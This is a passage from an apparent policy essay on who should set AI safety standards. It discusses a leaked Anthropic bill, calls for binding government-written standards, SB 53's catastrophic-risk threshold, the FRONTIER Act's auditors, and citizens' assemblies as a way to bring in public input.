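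Companies also draft bills. In October 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill served the company's business interests and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. The leak let outsiders read and criticise the draft, whereas only Microsoft and OpenAI could see most of their AGI clause while it was in force.

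Elected governments could counter corporate influence by setting the standards themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause in asking Senate leaders for binding, government-written standards and mandatory independent audits. Aguilera Briones applies the argument between countries with the idea of *definitional sovereignty*, a country's ability to challenge, apply and revise a definition it imports. A country that adopted an American company's definition of AGI without this ability would also adopt the company's judgement about when the country's laws should take effect.

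Government control doesn't by itself give ordinary people a say, and they have good reason to want one. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a companion chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different towns, they might not count as one incident. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June federal draft left out the single-incident condition. Choosing between these versions doesn't require expertise in machine learning. The July FRONTIER Act would leave an even bigger value judgement to private auditors, who would assess whether a developer's precautions were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

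The main objection to consulting the public is that most people can't tell whether 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations is the better threshold, and that consultation takes time when models improve every few months. Lawmakers could address much of this objection by dividing the work. A citizens' assembly could decide which harms matter, how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the consequences of a mistake. Engineers could then choose and update the measurements, explaining each change in terms of the assembly's decisions. The FRONTIER Act would require its regulator to use the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, which lets anyone comment on a proposal. This costs less than an assembly, but it favours people who know about the proposal and have time to respond, many of whom will work for AI companies.
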